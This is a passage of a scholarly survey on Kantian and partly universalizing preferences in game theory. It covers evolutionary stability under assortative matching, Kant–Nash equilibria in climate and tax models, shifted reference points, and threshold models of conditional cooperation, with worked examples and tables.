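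Unrelated people can also meet assortatively. Alger and Weibull describe business students who form partnerships after graduating. Suppose a class has 100 students, a new teacher changes the ethics of an average of 40 of them, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. Then σ is about 0.2.

Under random matching σ is 0, so the stable weight is 0 and only pure selfishness survives. This agrees with Curry and Roemer's finding that Nash optimizers drive out universalizers when types are hidden. A Nash optimizer earns κ²/2 more in the contribution game than a partial universalizer would in its place, whichever type it meets. A small κ reduces this disadvantage and slows the partial universalizers' decline, but reversing the decline requires assortativity.

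### What the theorem requires

The general theorem is much broader than the contribution game. It lets a very wide range of preferences compete, including altruism, a dislike of inequality and a fixed commitment to one action. Selection still picks out homo moralis with κ = σ, or something that behaves like it. The main conditions are these:

- Agents don't know their partner's type. They know how common the types are and how likely they are to meet each one, and each type plays a best reply by its own standard.
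- Assortativity comes from outside the model. Agents can't choose partners, and a type can't change whom its members meet.
- When everyone is homo moralis with κ = σ, each agent has a single best reply to what the others do.

The result that other types are unstable also requires the potential newcomers to include, for every action, a type that always takes it. Even then, selfishness isn't always unstable when σ is above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, an agent with κ below ¼ defects among its own type, so selection favors neither it nor a Nash optimizer. Siblings, with σ = ½, are well above that threshold, and Alger and Weibull's business partners are just below it.

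Setting κ = σ gives a rare type no advantage, because the common type already takes the action that would serve a rare newcomer best. Alger and Weibull (2016) stress that this differs from group selection, in which groups that do well replace groups that do badly. The weight does not maximize the population's payoff. If everyone in the contribution game had κ = ½, they would earn 1.875 each, less than the 2 that full universalizers would earn.

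In the 2016 paper, Alger and Weibull imagine a two-player game in which the players are types rather than individuals, and a type's payoff is what its members would earn on average as rare newcomers. A stable action must be a Nash equilibrium of this game. *The genetical evolution of social preferences* (2025) reaches a related result for genetic evolution. In a population that no new behavioral rule can invade, individuals must use strategies that are Nash equilibria of a "lineage fitness game". The paper's subtitle refers to "the categorical imperatives of Hamilton, Kant and Nash", where Hamilton is the biologist William Hamilton, who explained that evolution favors helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. In the contribution game, a lineage's best response to the behavior of other lineages is for its members to give 1 + σ, so the members partly universalize while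 the lineage plays a Nash strategy.

The theorem also implies that one person can have different degrees of morality in different settings. Alger and Weibull expect someone to be quite moral within the family, where σ is high, and quite selfish in a market, where it is low. If people can see which group a partner belongs to but not the partner's values, the model predicts some morality within groups and none between them. κ is therefore a poor model of a universalizer who thinks that duties extend to strangers.

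### A counterexample and an altruistic rival

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a mistake in the 2013 theorem. In their counterexample, two people put effort into a task, and the larger effort counts for more than the smaller. With σ = ½, homo moralis puts in 1.5 and earns 3.75. A rare type that randomly puts in either 1.45 or 1.55 earns about 3.7512 and can invade, which contradicts the theorem.

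The difference is tiny. It arises because Homo moralis imagines a partner who makes exactly the same effort, while two members of the rare type randomize separately. Their efforts therefore differ half the time, which helps them when the larger effort counts for more. Akdeniz and colleagues call this a "relatively minor failure" and repair the theorem by restricting the preferences that newcomers may have. The restriction excludes a type that prefers both 1.45 and 1.55 to anything in between.

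A more serious problem arises if partners can use a coin toss to divide the work. Suppose each person's payoff is four times the larger effort, minus the square of their own effort. The smaller effort adds nothing, so one person should work and the other should rest. With σ = ½, the homo moralis who wins the toss makes an effort of 2. The loser should rest but still makes an effort of 1, because it gives weight to the case in which its partner also makes the smaller effort. They earn 5.5 each on average.

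Suppose ordinary altruists arrive who maximize their own payoff plus half of their partner's. The altruist who should work puts in 3, and the one who should rest does nothing. While rare, altruists earn 6.5 on average, so they can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues describe homo moralis as wasting real payoff on imaginary payoffs, and this seems the best argument against it. An agent that asks what would happen if both did the same has trouble with any task that requires people to do different things.

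Altruists and homo moralis behave the same way in many games. In the contribution game, an altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight of α contributes 1 + α, as does homo moralis with κ = α. Akdeniz and colleagues also define a corrected homo moralis, which imagines its partner randomizing with the same probabilities but independently. They prove that whatever a population of these agents does in equilibrium, a population of altruists with α = σ could do too.

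If the smaller effort counts instead of the larger, altruists with α = ½ can settle on any common effort from 0 to 3, while homo moralis with κ = ½ settles between 1 and 2. Rare types can invade altruists who settle outside the range from 1 to 2. So neither kind of preference is more stable in every game, but people who behave as the theorem predicts may be altruists who never universalize.

### Does the explanation fit people?

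Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortativity and hidden preferences explain human morality. Other primates live in groups with comparable levels of relatedness, and many species treat kin differently from strangers, yet morality is presumably unique to humans. People are also unusually good at working out what others want, so the assumption that preferences are hidden fits humans worse than most animals. Human morality also covers unrelated people, with whom genetic assortativity is zero. Shared culture could supply some assortativity, since human groups differ more in culture than in genes.

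Assortativity may not help cooperators. If agents compete for survival with the same neighbors they cooperate with, a generous agent strengthens its own competitors. When competition is as local as cooperation, the two effects cancel out and selection favors selfishness. The theorem avoids this by assuming that a higher payoff always means more success. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019) instead study small groups connected by limited migration and state the result in terms of fitness. The preferences that no others can displace then combine self-interest with concern for what one's own fitness would be if others behaved the same way. These preferences have the same form as homo moralis, but an agent who holds them may not be generous with material payoffs.

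### Visible types

The stable weight changes if agents can see each other's types. Alger and Lehmann compare visible and hidden types in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, measuring assortativity by relatedness, r. They confirm that the stable weight is r when types are hidden. They also show that a population will usually move toward this weight in small steps, which the earlier theorem had not established.

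With visible types, an agent's weight also affects how its partner behaves. Let ρ be the change in the partner's action for each unit of change in the agent's own, when the agent's weight rises slightly. The stable weight, if it lies between 0 and 1, satisfies

κ = (r + ρ) / (1 + rρ).

In the contribution game, nobody reacts to a partner's generosity, so ρ is 0 and the weight is still r. If partners respond to generosity with more generosity, ρ is positive and the weight rises above r. On the lake, partners respond to restraint by fishing more, so ρ is negative and the weight falls below r. For siblings on the two-player lake, the formula gives a stable weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

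Full universalizers are never stable in this version of the model if they must apply the same weight to everyone. If agents can use one weight for their own type and another for everybody else, many combinations of weights are stable, including one in which agents universalize fully with their own type.

### When assortativity itself evolves

The theorem treats assortativity, σ, as a fact about the environment, but whom people spend time with depends partly on inheritance and learning. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, finds that the theorem fails when assortativity can evolve. Behavior is then unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium of the material game or if it is Pareto inefficient.

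The problem is severe in the contribution game, where no behavior passes both tests because the only Nash equilibrium, in which both players give 1, is inefficient. If everyone gives 1, newcomers who seek each other out and give 2 earn 2 each instead of 1.5. If everyone gives 2, newcomers who give 1 and mix with the rest of the population earn 2.5. A population that gives 1.5 can be invaded by both kinds of newcomer.

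How much this matters depends on how easily a type can change whom it interacts with. Siblings can't choose to be less related, so κ = σ is reasonably secure for behavior within families. It is less secure for business partnerships, where someone with selfish values could look for partners from a more generous school.

### Mixtures of types

Alger and Weibull ask which type can persist when it makes up the whole population. Ayoubi and Thurm, in *Exploring the diversity of social preferences*, a preliminary paper from 2018, ask whether two types can coexist. Both types must get the same average payoff, or one would displace the other, and together they must resist invasion by other types. Ayoubi and Thurm prove that such mixed populations exist in some symmetric games with two actions, and that the types involved depend on the game.

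Full universalizers and Nash optimizers can earn the same in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose joint cooperation pays 4 each, joint defection pays 1 each, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 6. With assortativity σ = ⅓, both types earn 8/3 when each makes up half the population. If Nash optimizers become more common, universalizers earn more than Nash optimizers, which brings the shares back to half and half. Nash optimizers take over when σ is ¼ or less, and universalizers take over when it is 0.4 or more.

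Equal earnings don't guarantee that the mixture will last, though. If the shares of the two types shift in this population, they return to where they were, but a newcomer that cooperates half the time at random would earn 2.75 and could invade. In another of their examples, a lone defector gets 4.5 and σ is 0.2. The two types again earn the same when each is half the population, this time 2.4, and the random cooperator earns slightly less. But if Nash optimizers become a little more common, they earn more than universalizers, so their share keeps growing. Lasting coexistence between full universalizers and Nash optimizers therefore needs more than the right level of assortativity.

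### Stable but still exploited

Stability depends on a type's average payoff, so we can infer little from it about what happens in a particular meeting. For example, a few Nash optimizers might enter a population of agents with κ = ½ playing the contribution game with σ = ½. When the two types meet, the partial universalizer gives 1.5 and earns 1.375, while the Nash optimizer gives 1 and earns 2. The partial universalizer is exploited in the strict sense, because it earns less than the 1.5 each would have earned if both had been Nash optimizers.

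The Nash optimizers still fail to spread. They meet one another half the time and earn 1.5 when they do, so they average 1.75. The partial universalizers almost always meet their own type and earn 1.875. This matching pattern protects the partial universalizers as a group, but it doesn't help an individual one that meets a Nash optimizer.

The weight is also safe only while σ stays at the value the weight adapted to. Suppose these agents moved to a population with random matching and kept giving 1.5. They would earn more on average than under all-Nash play as long as they made up over a quarter of the population. But Nash optimizers would earn 0.125 more than they did and gradually replace them. Once the partial universalizers' share fell below a quarter, they would be worse off than if everyone were a Nash optimizer.

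## Changing who and what is universalized

A partial universalizer still asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does, but gives the answer less weight. However, some of the other agents are Nash optimizers and will not act as it does. A universalizer could exclude them from this question, or include them but change the baseline from which it measures everyone's actions.

### Leaving the free-riders out

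Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017), in *A brave new world?*, call the players whom an agent imagines acting along with it the agent's co-movers. Every player is its own co-mover. If no player has any others, the scaling test leads to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if all players are co-movers, it leads to Roemer's multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In a Kant–Nash equilibrium, the universalizers are co-movers of one another and each Nash optimizer moves alone. Write x for the universalizers' actions and y for the Nash optimizers' actions. The outcome is a Kant–Nash equilibrium if every Nash optimizer is playing a best response and, for every universalizer i and every factor a ≥ 0,

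Vᵢ(x, y) ≥ Vᵢ(ax, y).

Only x is scaled, so a universalizer no longer imagines that free-riders will follow its example.

Suppose n players play the contribution game, each earning the total of all contributions minus x²/2. A Nash optimizer gives 1, as before. If k players universalize over one another, each sees that one more unit from all of them would return k to it, so each gives k. Compared with all-Nash play, each universalizer gains (k − 1)²/2 and each free-rider gains k(k − 1). A universalizer that counted all n players would give n. With ten players, the gains over all-Nash play are as follows:

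| Universalizers | Each gives | Each gains | Each free-rider gains | Each would gain by giving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −40.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −22.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.5 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |

A lone universalizer now acts like a Nash optimizer and loses nothing, and any group of two or more gains. Nobody is exploited, but free-riders still gain over twice as much as universalizers, so the relative loss remains.

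The universalizers need to know how many of them there are, but not who the others are, and they can still gain if their count is somewhat wrong. If three universalizers each believe there are four of them, each gives 4 and still gains 1.5. They break even if they believe there are five, and lose if they believe there are more.

An agent might also imagine that it belongs to a group bound to follow a common strategy, when no such group exists. In the contribution game, an agent that imagines a group of four gives 4, and loses 4.5 if nobody else does the same. This is another form of partial universalization, in which the size of the imagined group replaces the weight κ. It protects the agent from free-riders only to the extent that the imagined group matches a real one.

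Grafton and colleagues apply their equilibrium to climate change. Each country in their model benefits from its own emissions and is harmed by total world emissions. They prove that there is exactly one Kant–Nash equilibrium in which all countries emit something. The universalizing countries emit less than the others, and act as if they had merged into a single country that plays Nash against the rest. As the share of universalizing countries rises, the environment improves and both types of country are better off. The same holds in a version that follows emissions over time.

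### When free-riders react

Universalizers can earn less by acting like a single player. With three fishers on the lake instead of two, Nash optimizers take 3 each and earn 9 each. If two of the three universalize over each other, they behave like one fisher. The pair takes 4 between them, the third fisher also takes 4, and each side earns 16. The two universalizers split their 16 and get only 8 each, so the third fisher exploits them. Economists know the same effect from mergers, where two of three equal firms can lose by merging because their rival expands.

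With ten fishers, universalizers who count only one another need to number at least nine before they earn more than under all-Nash play. Unconditional universalizers, who count everyone, need only eight. Leaving out the free-riders makes universalizers worse off whenever there are three to nine of them. For example, five who count all ten fishers each take 0.6 and earn 0.9, while five who count only one another each take about 0.34 and earn 0.59. The latter earn less because they treat the free-riders' large catches as fixed and reduce their own in response, and the free-riders then fish even more.

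The repair works in the contribution game because a Nash optimizer gives 1 whatever the others do. Emissions may resemble either game. If every tonne does the same harm, a selfish country's best level of emissions doesn't depend on what others emit. If each tonne does more harm than the one before, cuts by some countries reduce the harm from each further tonne, so the rest emit more.

Free-riders can also respond in ways that help. Eichner and Pethig (2019), in *Kant-Nash tax competition*, model two countries that tax capital to pay for public services. Capital moves to the country with lower taxes, so two Nash optimizers set taxes too low. A universalizing country, which imagines both tax rates scaling together, sets a higher rate, and a Nash optimizer responds by raising its rate too. This makes the race to the bottom less severe. But when capital is fairly scarce, which is the case Eichner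 and Pethig focus on, the universalizer is still worse off than if both countries were Nash optimizers.

In the model, each government then chooses its type out of self-interest. In some economies, universalizing is the best reply to a universalizer, so both governments can settle on it. In others, the choice between types is a prisoner's dilemma, and both choose the Nash type.

### Treaties and moral countries

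Countries that sign a climate treaty deliberately form a group of co-movers. In the standard model, the members choose the emissions that maximize their joint payoff, taking outsiders' emissions as given. If we count each cut in emissions as a contribution and every tonne does the same harm, this model is the contribution game, and the k members of a treaty act like k universalizers.

The difficulty is getting selfish countries to join. In a treaty of four, each member gains 4.5, but a country that left would gain 6 by free-riding on the other three. In a treaty of three, a member gains 2 whether it stays or leaves. This reproduces a well-known result from the early 1990s that a stable treaty among identical selfish countries has at most three members. If each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last, the limit falls to two.

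In *International Environmental Agreements When Countries Behave Morally*, Eichner and Pethig (2022) give countries two moral concerns. A country with emissions morality asks what would happen if all countries emitted as much as it does. A country with membership morality asks what would happen if all countries made the same choice it did about joining the agreement. Each concern has a weight between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight goes to ordinary self-interest.

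With a hundred countries, a membership weight of 0.1 produces a stable treaty of 13 members, and a weight of 0.4 produces one of 68. Above about 0.497, every country joins. Emissions morality leaves the treaty at three members for any weight below 1.

Emissions morality can do more good than membership morality. In the contribution-game form of the same example, full cooperation would be worth 4,900.5 to each country. With a membership weight of 0.1, the 13 members cut 21.7 each and gain about 34, while each outsider cuts 1 and gains 269. A member that left would gain about 238 instead, so only its morality keeps it in. With an emissions weight of 0.1, three countries sign, but the other 97 cut 10.9 each on their own, and every country gains over 900. Membership morality does more good only at higher weights, and the size of a treaty is a poor guide to how well countries are doing.

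Economists disagree about whether treaties and Kantian motives support or replace each other. Ulph and Ulph (2024), in *International cooperation and Kantian moral behaviour*, find that they are complements, with more countries joining as they give more weight to Kantian reasoning. Weights well below 1 are enough for full cooperation. In their 2023 working paper of the same title, they report that Eichner and Pethig's model reaches full membership above a critical weight of less than ⅔, but argue that the model misdescribes how a partly moral country decides whether to join. Ulph and Ulph's own account of that decision yields larger treaties and lower emissions for the same weights.

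*How Important Are IEAs for Mitigation* (2024) changes Eichner and Pethig's earlier model so that a country imagines each of the others following its example with some probability. With emissions morality alone, even the three-country treaty is no longer stable. This is probably because a country that has already made large cuts finds further cuts expensive, so a treaty that requires them is no longer worth joining. If countries put equal weight on both concerns, no treaty is stable at low weights, although payoffs still rise with the weight. At some intermediate weight, the treaty suddenly expands to include every country.

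In all of these models, countries join more readily if they ask what would happen if everyone joined. Depending on the model, moral restraint on emissions may help a treaty, leave it at three members or make it collapse. This disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how each model describes the decision to join, and the papers don't test those descriptions against the behavior of governments.

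The models also hold moral weights fixed, but outside rules might change them. Bezin and Ponthière cite a study of irrigation systems in which farmers maintained the canals less well where a local government had enforced the rules. Where a government agency allocated the water, farmers also tended to pay less into the village fund. Both findings fit Bezin and Ponthière's model, in which a quota reduces the number of universalizers, but governments may have intervened where cooperation was already poor.

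### Moving the reference point

A universalizer can also apply the scaling test to everyone but change which action counts as zero. Multiplying that action by any factor leaves it unchanged. Sloev and Lianos call it the reference point and show that moving it can remove the free-rider's advantage.

Take the two-player contribution game and start with the usual reference point, a contribution of zero. The Nash optimizer gives 1. If the universalizer gives x, scaling both contributions by a would earn it

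ax + a − (ax)²/2.

The universalizer is satisfied only if this is highest at a = 1, which requires x² − x = 1, so x is about 1.618. The universalizer then earns 1.309 and the free-rider 2.118. Two Nash optimizers would have earned 1.5 each, so the free-rider exploits the universalizer, though less severely than when the universalizer gives 2 and earns 1.

On the two-player lake, the same test leaves a universalizer as badly off as the altruist that wanted the total catch to be 6. The universalizer wants both catches scaled down whenever the total exceeds 6, so it ends up not fishing, while the free-rider earns 36.

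If the reference point is instead the Nash contribution of 1, only what a player gives above 1 counts as its action. The Nash optimizer's action is then zero, and scaling leaves it at zero. The universalizer can no longer imagine its partner giving more, so its best response is to give nothing extra. Both give 1 and earn 1.5. Two universalizers can still give 2 each, which is 1 above the reference point, and earn 2 each.

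| Reference point | Universalizer with a Nash optimizer | Nash optimizer with a universalizer | Two universalizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.309 | 2.118 | 2 each |
| Nash contribution | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 each |

With the new reference point, universalizers and Nash optimizers do equally well against Nash optimizers, but universalizers do better against universalizers. If universalizers make up a share k of the population and players meet at random, a universalizer earns 1.5 + 0.5k on average and a Nash optimizer always earns 1.5. Of the two types, only universalizers are therefore evolutionarily stable.

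These numbers again rely on the convention that two universalizers settle on the efficient outcome. It matters more here than with a reference point of zero, because the worse solution, in which each gives 1, is now the ordinary Nash outcome, which seems easy to get stuck in.

### Whether this differs from switching rules

In Curry and Roemer's model with visible types, a universalizer switches to Nash play when it meets a Nash optimizer. Sloev and Lianos emphasize that their universalizer never switches, since it applies the same test to everyone. In their game, however, both kinds of universalizer give 2 to a universalizer and 1 to a Nash optimizer, and both produce the same payoffs.

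The new reference point also has the same effect as excluding free-riders from the universalization question. If k of n players universalize in the contribution game and count only what they give above 1, each of them gives k, just as in the Kant–Nash equilibrium. The free-riders are still included in the question, but scaling doesn't change what they give.

The rules lead to different choices when a partner is neither a full universalizer nor a Nash optimizer. If the partner gives 1 + z, a universalizer using the scaling test gives 1 + √z. For example, it gives 1.5 to a partial universalizer who gives 1.25. An agent that switched to Nash play against anyone less than a full universalizer would give only 1. An agent using the scaling test thus rewards partial generosity without having to sort its partners into types.

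A selfish partner could take advantage of this. If it knew the rule and could commit first, it would do best to give about 1.63. The universalizer would respond with 1.79, and the partner would earn 2.10, slightly more than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. The universalizer would earn 1.81, less than its partner but still more than under all-Nash play.

To apply the test, the universalizer has to know both what its partner gives and the Nash contribution, which depends on the payoffs. Sloev and Lianos assume that players can observe each other's types. It would also be enough for the universalizer to see its partner's contribution before choosing its own. But if both players move at once and neither knows the other's type, the universalizer has to guess. If it guesses that its partner universalizes, it gives 2, and a Nash optimizer exploits it as before. Moving the reference point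 changes how a universalizer responds to known free-riders but doesn't help it identify them.

### Who picks the reference point

Sloev and Lianos leave the choice of reference point to future work, and their other 2026 paper shows how much depends on it. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, any efficient outcome in which everyone's action is positive becomes a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium for some choice of reference points. These can differ between players, and each acts as a minimum for its player.

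Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In the two-player contribution game, suppose the first player's contribution is measured from zero and the second's from 2.25. Contributions of 1.5 and 3 then pass the scaling test for both players. The first earns 3.375 and the second earns 0, although both universalize and the outcome is efficient. The second player would have earned 1.5 if both had been Nash optimizers.

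Sloev and Lianos see this flexibility as an advantage because a society could set the minimums according to what it considers fair. They suggest that people find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on a final distribution, but they don't model how people would reach agreement. In this example, the second player has a strong reason to reject a minimum of 2.25. The Nash contribution is a more natural starting point, since each player would give it anyway. But players with different costs have different Nash contributions, and each player could gain by understating their own Nash contribution.

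The Kantian outcome can depend on the unit used to measure choices, as well as on the zero point. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) points out that describing the same choices in different units can change this outcome but leaves the Nash outcome unchanged. Suppose two countries would each emit 10 without any cuts, and treat their cuts as contributions. A universalizer facing a Nash optimizer cuts 1.62 and earns 1.31 if it imagines both countries scaling their cuts, but cuts at least 2.15 and earns at most 0.84 if it imagines them scaling their emissions. Two identical universalizers who settle on the same cut each choose 2 either way, so the problem is easy to miss in games where everyone universalizes.

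A universalizer might also choose its scale to its own advantage. *Moral Geometry* (2026) raises this possibility by making the scale part of a game between one universalizer and one Nash optimizer. In the two-player lake, suppose the universalizer measures catches by how far they depart from the Nash catch of 4, in either direction. The outcome where both fishers take 4 passes the test, but so does the outcome where the universalizer takes 6 and the Nash optimizer takes 3. In the second outcome, 3 is the Nash optimizer's best response to 6, and the universalizer would not want both departures scaled up or down. The universalizer earns 18 and the Nash optimizer earns 9, compared with 16 each under all-Nash play. Sloev and Lianos avoid this kind of result in their own game by allowing departures only in the cooperative direction.

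## Cooperating only when enough others do

An agent that can't tell which of the others are free-riders may still know roughly how many of them cooperate. A conditional Kantian universalizes only if it expects at least a certain share of the others, its threshold q, to do the same. An agent with q = 0 universalizes unconditionally. Roemer gives Nash optimizers a q of 1 because they never cooperate.

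That label makes sense if q is a share of the whole group, including the agent. If q were a share of the others only, an agent that needed all of them to cooperate would join in once they all did. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. He gives people who would never riot a threshold of 100 per cent, which the group can't reach without them.

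### Recycling and strikes

In Roemer's recycling example, each person recycles if they see or read that the share of their community recycling has reached their personal threshold. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or less. If a share r recycles this month, F(r) will recycle next month, so the share stops changing when F(r) = r. Roemer sketches a community with a stable equilibrium somewhere between 0 and 1. Universal recycling and no recycling are also equilibria, but a small disturbance moves the community away from them.

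Suppose that 60 per cent of people have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 40 per cent, and the rest have thresholds spread evenly between 80 and 100 per cent. If nobody recycles, nobody starts. But if 1 per cent do, that meets the thresholds of 1.5 per cent of people, and the share recycling climbs to 60 per cent within eleven months. If everyone recycles and then 1 per cent stop, the share falls to 98 per cent, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and finally 60, where it stays because nobody has a threshold between 40 and 80 per cent.

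Roemer also applies thresholds to strikes. In his model, each worker chooses a probability of striking, and a universalizer picks the one that would maximize their expected income if every worker chose it, which is often 1. Real strikes are seldom unanimous, which he attributes to workers who don't universalize. If the others universalize conditionally, a few people crossing the picket line can make the strike unravel. This complicates his view that threats are needed only to control a small number of Nash optimizers, because most strikers might go back to work if the threats stopped, even if fear isn't what motivates them.

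### Quasi-moral norms

According to Roemer, Jon Elster reserves the word "Kantian" for people with q = 0 and calls those with a q between 0 and 1 "quasi-moral". Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, explains that moral norms, such as telling the truth, often bind people whatever others do and whether or not anyone is watching. Social norms work when other people can see what a person does, while quasi-moral norms work when the person can see what others do. In a park, a social norm may keep someone from dropping litter because people are looking, and a quasi-moral norm may do so because nobody else has dropped any.

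When a city asks households to save water, neighbors can't tell who is doing so because they don't see one another's meters. Under its mayor Antanas Mockus, Bogotá announced total water consumption on television. People could then tell whether most others were saving water, which is all a conditional cooperator needs to know, even though they couldn't tell which households were saving.

Elster doubts that such a norm is properly moral. It obliges people to give to charity when many already give and another gift does little good, and it excuses them when few give and a gift would do a lot. He thinks a moral norm must determine what is right independently of whether others are acting rightly. This objection is strong when the earliest contributions do the most good, but weaker when a contribution is useless until enough others have made one, as with a bridge that takes five people's payments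 to build.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe a citizen who would vote for a law requiring everyone to recycle but doesn't recycle without the law. They argue that, under Kant's imperative, someone who would like everybody to recycle should recycle whether or not others do. A conditional Kantian could easily behave like this citizen in a town where few people recycle.

The norm "cooperate only if most others do" is also ambiguous. Elster notes that it may either permit or require people to hold back when most others don't cooperate. If it requires them to hold back, anyone who starts cooperating alone breaks the norm.

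### Matching a group's effort

A threshold tells an agent when to cooperate but not how much to give. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, proposes a principle that covers both. He calls unconditional universalizing "unconditional commitment", and doubts that ordinary people would accept it. His own principle of reciprocity runs as follows:

Suppose person i belongs to a group whose other members each make an effort of at least e towards some public good. If the level of effort that i would most like everyone in the group to make, including i, is at least e, then i owes it to the other members to make an effort of at least e.

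In the ten-player contribution game, a selfish player gives 1 and a universalizer would like everyone to give 10. If the other nine give 6 each, a follower of Sugden's principle must give 6. If they give 12 each, it must give 10, because 10 is the most it would want everyone to give.

Any collection of people counts as a group, including "everyone who gives at least this much", so a single free-rider doesn't cancel the duty. Suppose three of the ten players are Nash optimizers and give 1. The other seven would like one another to give 7, the amount seven universalizers give in the Kant–Nash equilibrium, and each must match what the rest give, up to 7. But they could also all give 3, or 1, without anyone failing in a duty. Sugden acknowledges that a society of moral citizens can get stuck contributing nothing, even though everyone would contribute if they knew the others would. He calls this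 the assurance problem.

In the ten-player fund, contributors gain only if there are at least four of them. Under Sugden's principle, a player therefore has a duty to contribute once three others do, and not before. A player that follows this principle and counts the others correctly never contributes at a loss.

Players who differ from one another don't get the same protection. In the lopsided contribution game, where giving costs the second player half as much, the second player gives 2 out of pure self-interest. The first would most like both to give 2, so it has to do the same. The first then earns 2, compared with 2.5 if both were Nash optimizers, while the second earns 3 instead of 2. The first player loses by reciprocating even though the second gives just as much and so isn't a free-rider. Sugden leaves open how to measure effort, and the loss depends on the measure. If effort meant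 the cost each player bears, the first would have to give only 1.41 and would earn 2.41.

### Ten agents with different thresholds

Suppose ten agents play the fund game repeatedly, and each contributes if enough others did in the previous round. The first agent needs no others, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs all nine. Nobody is contributing at the start. The first agent contributes in the first round, the second joins in the second, and by the tenth round everyone is contributing.

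Suppose a permanent free-rider replaces the agent that needs no others. If nobody is contributing, nobody will start. If the other nine are already contributing, the agent that needs 9 others sees only 8, so it stops. The agent that needs 8 then sees only 7 and stops too. One agent drops out in each round until the agent that needs 1 is alone and stops.

The damage depends on which agent the free-rider replaces:

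| Agent replaced | Contributors left | Net gain of each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Needs 9 others | 9 | 1.7 |
| Needs 5 others | 5 | 0.5 |
| Needs 2 others | 2 | −0.4 |
| Needs 0 others | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the only agents still contributing are those that need no other contributors or just one. Their thresholds are too low for this game, so the free-riders exploit them. But conditional agents generally lose less than unconditional ones. An unconditional universalizer among nine free-riders loses 0.7 in every round. When cooperation unravels completely, even the last conditional agent to give up loses only in its last three rounds of contributing, for a total of 1.2.

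Granovetter has a similar example with 100 people in a square, whose thresholds for rioting run from 0 to 99. One person breaks a window, a second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. The number of people who cooperate is therefore poor evidence of how willing people are to cooperate.

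Some conditional groups are less fragile. If all ten agents follow Sugden's principle and each needs three others to contribute, then once all are contributing, six could become free-riders and the other four would continue. A seventh defection would end cooperation. But to start cooperating, this group needs three agents that contribute unconditionally, whereas the group with thresholds from 0 to 9 needs only one.

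In that group, the starter loses 0.7 in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.1 in the third. It gains from the fourth round on, and by the sixth it has more than made up its losses. If nobody follows, it keeps losing 0.7 a round.

### Who starts

Alger and Bayer (2024), in *Norms and norm change*, derive people's thresholds from their preferences instead of assuming them. A person in their model cares about their own payoff and puts a weight γ on what they would get if everyone acted as they do. They also dislike sacrificing more than others, with strength α, and sacrificing less than others, with strength β. In the ten-player fund, such a person contributes if the share of others who contribute is at least

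(0.7 + α − 2γ) / (α + β).

Someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 contributes regardless of what the others do if γ is 0.6. If γ is 0.4, they contribute only when at least half of the others do, and if γ is 0.2, only when all of the others do. If γ is below 0.2, they never contribute.

Someone who doesn't compare sacrifices (α and β both 0) always contributes if γ is at least 0.35 and never contributes otherwise, however many others do. So in this model people cooperate conditionally because they compare their sacrifices with those of others, not because they universalize. Even a person with no Kantian concern would contribute if everyone else did, provided their β was at least 0.7.

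Chaudhuri's survey of public goods experiments reports that many participants contribute more when they expect a higher average contribution from their group. This behavior fits Roemer's conditional Kantians, Sugden's principle and a simple dislike of unequal sacrifice, so experiments on conditional cooperation are hard to interpret.

Alger and Bayer prove that a group in which nobody contributes can stay that way only if it has no committed contributors, people who would contribute even alone. Everyone can contribute only if nobody is committed to not contributing. They illustrate the model with preferences estimated from 95 participants in an earlier experiment. Relatively few of these people are conditional contributors, and a sizable share are committed contributors. In simulations that begin with no contributions, the group settles within two to four rounds at the highest level of cooperation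 it can sustain. This is an encouraging sign that some people will contribute first, but it is a prediction from estimated preferences rather than an observation of a group's behavior.

Starters also have to know that contributing is worthwhile. Suppose everyone wrongly believes that contributing isn't worthwhile even if all do it, and then some people learn the truth. Cooperation begins only if at least one of the informed is willing to contribute alone. Some of the uninformed may follow because they dislike sacrificing less than others. A strong Kantian concern makes them less likely to follow, since they still believe it would be better if nobody contributed.

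### Miscounting and pessimism

Agents may also misjudge how many others are cooperating. Suppose each of the original ten agents always counts one contributor too few. The starter contributes, but the agent that needs one other contributor counts none and stays out. The starter remains the only contributor and loses 0.7 in every round. Even if all ten agents contributed at first, they would drop out until only the starter was left.

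If the agents always count one contributor too many, the group with the free-rider no longer needs a starter. The agent that needs one other contributor thinks there is one, so it contributes, and the rest follow one by one. All nine end up contributing, and each gains 1.7 because of the mistake.

Occasional errors do less harm. If one of the original ten fails to contribute for a single round, everyone is contributing again two rounds later. In the group with the free-rider, a single accidental contribution has no lasting effect.

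In larger groups, random errors can help more. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, changed Granovetter's model so that a person's probability of joining rises gradually around their threshold. If T is the threshold and L is the share already taking part, both in per cent, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a smaller m means more randomness. With m = 0.2, someone who needs two rioters joins a single rioter with a probability of about 45 per cent, so the missing threshold of 1 is unlikely to stop the riot for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made outcomes more predictable, because it carried groups past small gaps of this kind. It could also set off collective action in groups with too few starters. The same randomness makes some participants drop out, but if thresholds are fairly low they usually return.

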